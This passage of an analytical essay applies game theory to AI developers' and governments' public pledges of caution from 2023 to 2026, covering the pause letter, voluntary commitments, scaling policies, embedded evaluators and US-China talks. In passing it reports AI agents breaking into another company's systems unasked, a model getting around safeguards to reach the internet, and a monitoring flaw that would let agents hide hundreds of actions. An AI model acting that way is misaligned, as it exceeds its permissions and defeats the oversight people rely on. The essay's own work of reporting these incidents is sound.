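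The results change if a message sometimes leaks. People who learn that a reassurance led to peace may trust one another from then on, but if they learn that one failed, they may never trust a reassurance again. Both outcomes are possible under the same conditions, and leaked failures can make conflicts last longer. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore recommend public pledges only where people are likely to trust one another after a first success, or where the pledges would prevent many conflicts. Otherwise they prefer private channels.

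In one formal model, free messages convey nothing because every type of sender wants the other side to cooperate. Advice drawn from that model therefore applies most directly to messages that cost the sender something. But if outsiders see an AI developer break a free public pledge to a rival, later pledges might be harder to believe.

### "We will slow if you do"

A conditional pledge combines a promise to hold back if the rival does with a threat to race if the rival does not. Each half is believable only if the speaker would want to carry it out when the time came. Suppose the speaker can see what its rival has done before it acts. The payoffs for the four games described earlier give these answers:

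| Game | If the rival holds back, does keeping the promise pay? | If the rival races, does carrying out the threat pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | No (50, against 60 for racing) | Yes (5, against −20 for holding back) |
| Stag hunt | Yes (50 against 40) | Yes (−10 against −30) |
| Chicken | No (50 against 60) | No (−25 against −20) |
| Caution is dominant | Yes (50 against 40) | No (−40 against −30) |

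Suppose one side pledges to be cautious if its rival is cautious and to race if its rival races. It wants to do both only in a stag hunt. In chicken, it wants to race if its rival is cautious and be cautious if its rival races. Rivals who disagree about which game they are in will therefore disagree about whether the pledge means anything.

In the stag hunt, a conditional pledge has an advantage over a plain one. A developer that must choose without seeing its rival's choice should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the rival will too. If it goes first and the rival responds, it gets −10 by racing, because either type of rival will then race too. By holding back, it gets 50 from a careful rival and −30 from a racer, so it should hold back if it is at least 25% sure that its rival is careful. The threshold is lower mainly because the threat removes the developer's chance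 of getting 40 by racing alone.

That advantage depends on the rival noticing that the developer is racing. If a careful rival notices in time with probability q, and otherwise holds back, the developer needs to be at least 20 ÷ (30 + 50q) sure that the rival is careful, which is about 36% when q is one half.

A conditional pledge is still not self-signaling. A racer would say "we will slow if you do" because it gets 40 if its rival slows first and −10 if neither slows. The offer is even safer if the racer thinks the condition will never be met. A company that promises to stop once every competitor in the world has stopped may never have to do anything, however sincere it sounds.

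Two honest developers can also race indefinitely without breaking their word if each says it will slow down when the other does. They need to agree on a date to slow down, or one of them has to go first. Small steps also help. If restraint could be divided into ten equal steps, and each developer checked the other before taking the next one, a developer that trusted a racer would lose about 2 instead of 20, and one that deceived its rival would gain about 5 instead of 50. Small steps help less if most of the prize depends on the last one.

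### Questions for a rival to ask

The most useful question about a pledge of caution is whether a determined racer would also have made it. Suppose careful developers always make a particular pledge, and a rival in the stag hunt needs to be at least two-thirds sure that a developer is careful. If the rival starts out 50% sure, the pledge is enough only if at most half of all racers would also make it. If the rival starts out 20% sure, the limit is one racer in eight.

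Some narrower questions can help a rival to estimate that share:

- Who else heard the pledge, and would they make life harder for a racer if they believed it?
- If everyone did what the speaker proposes, would the speaker move up in the race?
- Did the speaker admit that it would race anywhere else?
- How much could it have gained by breaking its earlier promises?
- If the pledge has a condition, can the rival meet it, and would the speaker notice?

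## What have pledges between AI rivals conveyed so far?

Since 2023, developers and governments have made enough public pledges of caution for their rivals to compare those pledges with what followed. The comparison is difficult because a company that slows down after a rival's pledge may have other reasons, such as a laboratory accident, a lawsuit or a coming law. The pledge conveyed information only if the company slowed down because it believed the rival.

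### Musk and the 2023 pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it. He had registered a new AI company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March. He announced the company on 12 July, more than two months before a six-month pause would have ended, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, that November.

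The letter proposed a ceiling at GPT-4's level, and Musk's company had no model close to it. A pause would have held OpenAI back while he caught up, so he had reason to sign whether he feared AI, wanted to win, or both. A rival that knew the two dates could learn almost nothing from his signature about how hard X.AI would race.

No leading developer announced a pause. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had then. His objection would have applied even if he had trusted every signatory.

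### What sixteen companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangers, sharing information about risks, and protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No company promised to slow down, and the eighth commitment included support for developing frontier AI, the most advanced systems, to help with problems such as climate change and cancer. So a company that intended to race could sign without changing its plans.

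Wang and her co-authors later checked what the companies had done. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The items that concern sharing information produced very different results:

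| Item | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the first result to market forces, since a company that reports what its model can do is also advertising it. A company racing its rivals would publish such reports anyway. Letting a government body test unreleased models is more demanding, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to it.

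The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit 17%.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. A company that guarded its weights well and said nothing about it would score zero, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Wang and colleagues also marked generously in places, giving credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. The scores can't show whether the commitments changed anything, either. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and her co-authors suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. If so, a rival can learn from a high score what kind of company it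 is dealing with, but the company's signature added little.

The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, stating what they did to meet each one and what they would have done anyway.

### Why Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic made a more specific promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic gave up little by promising this at the time, when its models were well short of the level at which the promise would matter.

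A new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). As the title suggests, the reason was competition. A company with a long lead risks little by pausing, so under the new policy Anthropic would be cautious mainly when caution was unlikely to hurt its competitive position.

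Rivals may have learned more from Anthropic withdrawing its promise than from the promise itself. A company that only wanted to look careful could have left the promise in place until the time came to keep it. Anthropic instead gave up some of its reputation by admitting in advance that it would not stop while others were close behind. This gives rivals reason to believe the message, which is roughly "we will race if you do".

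Anthropic acted more cautiously in the same months than its new policy required. It held back a powerful model called Mythos from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that it had probably given up a large part of a several-month lead by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter. But he wrote this after the fact, and a rival in February would have seen only the weaker policy.

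Other companies also retreated. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published an index in which seven outside reviewers graded nine AI companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. Musk's xAI, formerly X.AI, failed and did not answer the institute's survey.

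Axios noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers' judgment that these companies were "moving the goalposts" may be harsher than a neutral panel's would have been, but Anthropic's case shows that the retreat was real. Four companies may have retreated because each saw the others doing so, as developers in a stag hunt would, or because their models all came close to the old thresholds at about the same time. The index doesn't show which explanation is right. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, was also encouraged that more than half of the companies had answered the survey, when almost none had been interested at first.

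### What a thousand employees made public

Also in July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatories in one version. They warned that automated AI research might advance capabilities faster than people could understand or control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google.

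John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A public list of signatories can thus help developers like the two frightened ones described earlier, who raced because neither was sure what the other knew.

A company that intended to race could also have signed, since the statement committed no company to anything. Such a company would have had more trouble getting hundreds of its own staff to sign, because they have their own opinions and can work elsewhere. The list of signatories is therefore better evidence of what researchers at rival companies think than of what those companies will do. But many signatories took little risk, because their own bosses had signed.

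The signatories also wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The statement showed that many people in the industry were afraid, but also that many of them expected the race to continue. That expectation is less helpful to reveal, because in a stag hunt a player who expects the others to race has reason enough to join them.

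Schulman wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Amodei took up the idea in September and borrowed the statement's phrase for the title of his essay, but he gave different reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as AI systems became better at helping to build their successors, and that an incident at OpenAI had alarmed him. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

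### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk endorsed it an hour later and Altman at 12:30. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that "the direction is correct" but the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, thought it might be remembered as the day AI changed. He also reported that Musk had never before joined an industry-wide call for a slowdown, which overlooks the 2023 letter.

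Musk and Hassabis promised nothing, so a determined racer could have written either reply. Musk's company had failed the institute's index two months earlier, and it would have been odd for it to suddenly become careful. Altman promised to match Amodei's offer of employee-like access for outside evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to only the first of the three steps he proposed. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, some of which he called legally challenging without government support. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

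Critics focused on who was speaking. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine and agreed with him that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leader loses little if everyone slows down by the same amount. Karpf concluded that society should not entrust the pace of AI to Amodei.

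David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, proposed a test. If OpenAI and Anthropic did not slow down voluntarily, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The test is good because a company that only wanted rules for its rivals would fail it. Berkowitz likewise suspected that the companies were addressing politicians as much as one another. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pressing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

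Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the main dissenter. Three days after the essay, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His refusal made the other endorsements slightly more informative. Agreement would have shown nothing if every chief executive had felt obliged to agree, but Zuckerberg evidently thought he could decline. He also claimed to have taken a costly step while refusing the costless one, whereas a company that only wanted to seem cautious would do the opposite.

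On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Meta joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is an example of pooling, since the signatories included the company that had called for slowing down, the one that saw no need to, and one with a failing grade for safety.

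### Did the evaluators arrive?

The promise of embedded evaluators is the easiest of the September pledges to check. Anthropic kept it within five weeks. On 15 October it announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started receiving employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) linked the step to Amodei's essay and the White House accord.

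OpenAI took nine weeks and delivered less. It announced agreements on 16 November with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff with company laptops and office space | Six people from Apollo, plus teams from METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | A separate subject for each assessor, such as OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for METR |
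| Length | No end date announced | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
| Publication | No prior approval, with redactions limited to narrow categories | OpenAI may redact confidential information first |

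The Anthropic terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News reported that organisations on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

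Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's critics said Altman had not kept his word. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's post "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

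In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of the four organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in. But he found that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge, and that OpenAI described them as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. The accord requires less, so it was an easier promise for OpenAI to keep. A joint statement can therefore weaken a stronger promise that one signatory has already made.

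Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) puts more weight on Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and a rival reading its reports would then at least know where the gaps were.

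The difference in terms matters because a racer would find loose terms easier to accept. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of careful developers would accept either set, while 20% of racers would accept Anthropic's stricter terms and 60% would accept OpenAI's looser ones. A rival that first thought a developer was equally likely to be careful or a racer should become 82% sure it is careful if it accepts Anthropic's terms, but only 60% sure if it accepts OpenAI's. The true share of racers that would admit evaluators is unknown.

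### What outsiders found at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published a separate study it had done at Anthropic. It estimated that AI capabilities there were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quoted the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

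METR found that Anthropic was speeding up, though its chief executive, Amodei, had asked everyone to slow down. The finding is weaker evidence against his sincerity than it looks, since most of the period METR measured came before his essay. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the study had begun well before the pledge. The study is more useful as a baseline, because if METR repeats it in a year, rivals will have a better idea of whether Anthropic slowed down.

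Rivals cannot check the estimate themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but thought it was the right choice, because the details might show others how to go faster. The evidence that would best show a rival how fast a company is moving may also help the rival catch up. An evaluator that both companies trust can partly solve this problem by reporting its conclusions and keeping the details secret.

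An earlier exercise at OpenAI shows both the value and the limits of such access. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this. The exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August, a month before Altman's pledge, so his exchange with Amodei cannot have caused it, and OpenAI was already willing to let evaluators in.

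### A delay that outsiders can only partly check

On 30 November Anthropic took the step Sacks had asked for, with the six-week training delay and 14-day wait described earlier. It also held back general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Dozens of technical staff had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others were due to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

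Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a field where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and its rivals kept going, the delay would give away almost half of that lead. The actual loss is smaller because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research in the meantime.

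The newsletter Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. It also objected that the company kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq ten days later, and they rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. If investors reward a delay, even a company that is still racing has a reason to announce one. But the newsletter did not claim to know how much of the rise came from the essay, because an index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy.

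The objection about the date is weaker than it seems, for two reasons. METR's team now works inside Anthropic and could in principle notice if training began early. Anthropic had also already mentioned the delay in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, telling investors that it had recently put off pre-training a model by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. False statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so by the definitions used here, the claim had stopped being cheap talk a month before most people heard it. Tech Trenches therefore believed that Anthropic had moved something, though it still had only the company's word for the dates.

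In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors. This is only weak evidence of what Anthropic thought of its rivals' pledges, because lawyers put almost any conceivable risk into such documents. But Anthropic would have had less to warn about if it had expected OpenAI, Google and xAI to slow down with it.

### Did anyone slow down because a rival promised to?

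The clearest sign that a pledge influenced a rival is Altman's reply of 12 September. Two and a half hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman offered evaluators the same access Amodei had pledged, and OpenAI then let some of them in. Without Amodei's pledge, OpenAI would probably have promised less or promised it later.

That does not show that Altman came to believe Anthropic would be careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a different way one company's conduct can change another's. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect. Companies would then copy one another to keep their staff and reputation, even if none believed what the others said.

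OpenAI also had other reasons to open up to outsiders. California sued the company the week of its announcement, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, citing the company's mention of the White House accord. Because several causes pushed OpenAI toward the same decision, nobody outside the company can say how much the exchange of pledges contributed.

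The two companies gave different reasons for delaying their training. OpenAI delayed in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic said no incident had prompted its delay, and Amodei called it proactive (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Neither company said it had slowed down because it trusted the other to do the same.

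Amodei argued on 30 November that voluntary promises are not enough and that only a law could ensure that companies comply widely, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He thinks one company that did not comply could endanger everyone, and he does not seem to trust his rivals' promises enough to hold back for long.

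Google's conduct gives some reason for doubt. Hassabis had endorsed the direction of the September essay, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A company can release products quickly while developing their successors more slowly, and Google had probably planned these releases before September. Still, the releases gave rivals no sign that Hassabis's endorsement had changed Google's pace.

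### What Washington and Beijing told each other

States have made fewer such statements. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give anything up to make the statement, and neither can inspect the other's command system to check that it is complying.

The statement may still have conveyed a little. A state that automated its nuclear response to deter an attack would have reason to announce the system, since the threat deters only if the enemy knows about it. A denial from such a state would be surprising. A state that automated its forces for a fast first strike would prefer to hide the fact and would happily sign. The statement is therefore better evidence against the first kind of rival than the second. Both governments probably wanted to keep human control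 anyway, in which case caution was already the better choice for each and the statement changed neither side's plans.

The next agreement was broader and vaguer. After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and a Reuters report on the talks, the United States said both sides had agreed to that term, while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it. China's statement of 26 September referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

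This difference matters for the common knowledge of global risks that Abraham, Kavner and Moon thought the two countries needed. "Super intelligence" refers to a danger both might fear, while "AI" covers everything from chatbots to factory robots. If the governments have not agreed on what the dialogue is about, holding it does not yet show that they fear the same thing.

The incident channel may convey more than the dialogue. A government that uses it to report an accident with its own AI system is admitting something embarrassing, which it usually has little reason to invent. But a government that attacked deliberately might call it an accident, so a report is more credible if it comes before the other side notices any damage.

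Chinese officials can also read what American companies tell one another. In his September essay Amodei wrote that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. In the second essay he praised the White House for setting up the incident channel and supported keeping export controls on China. A reader in Beijing would conclude that the Americans intend to slow down only until a Chinese company catches up. That message is believable because the intention it reveals is unwelcome, but it gives China little reason to slow down.
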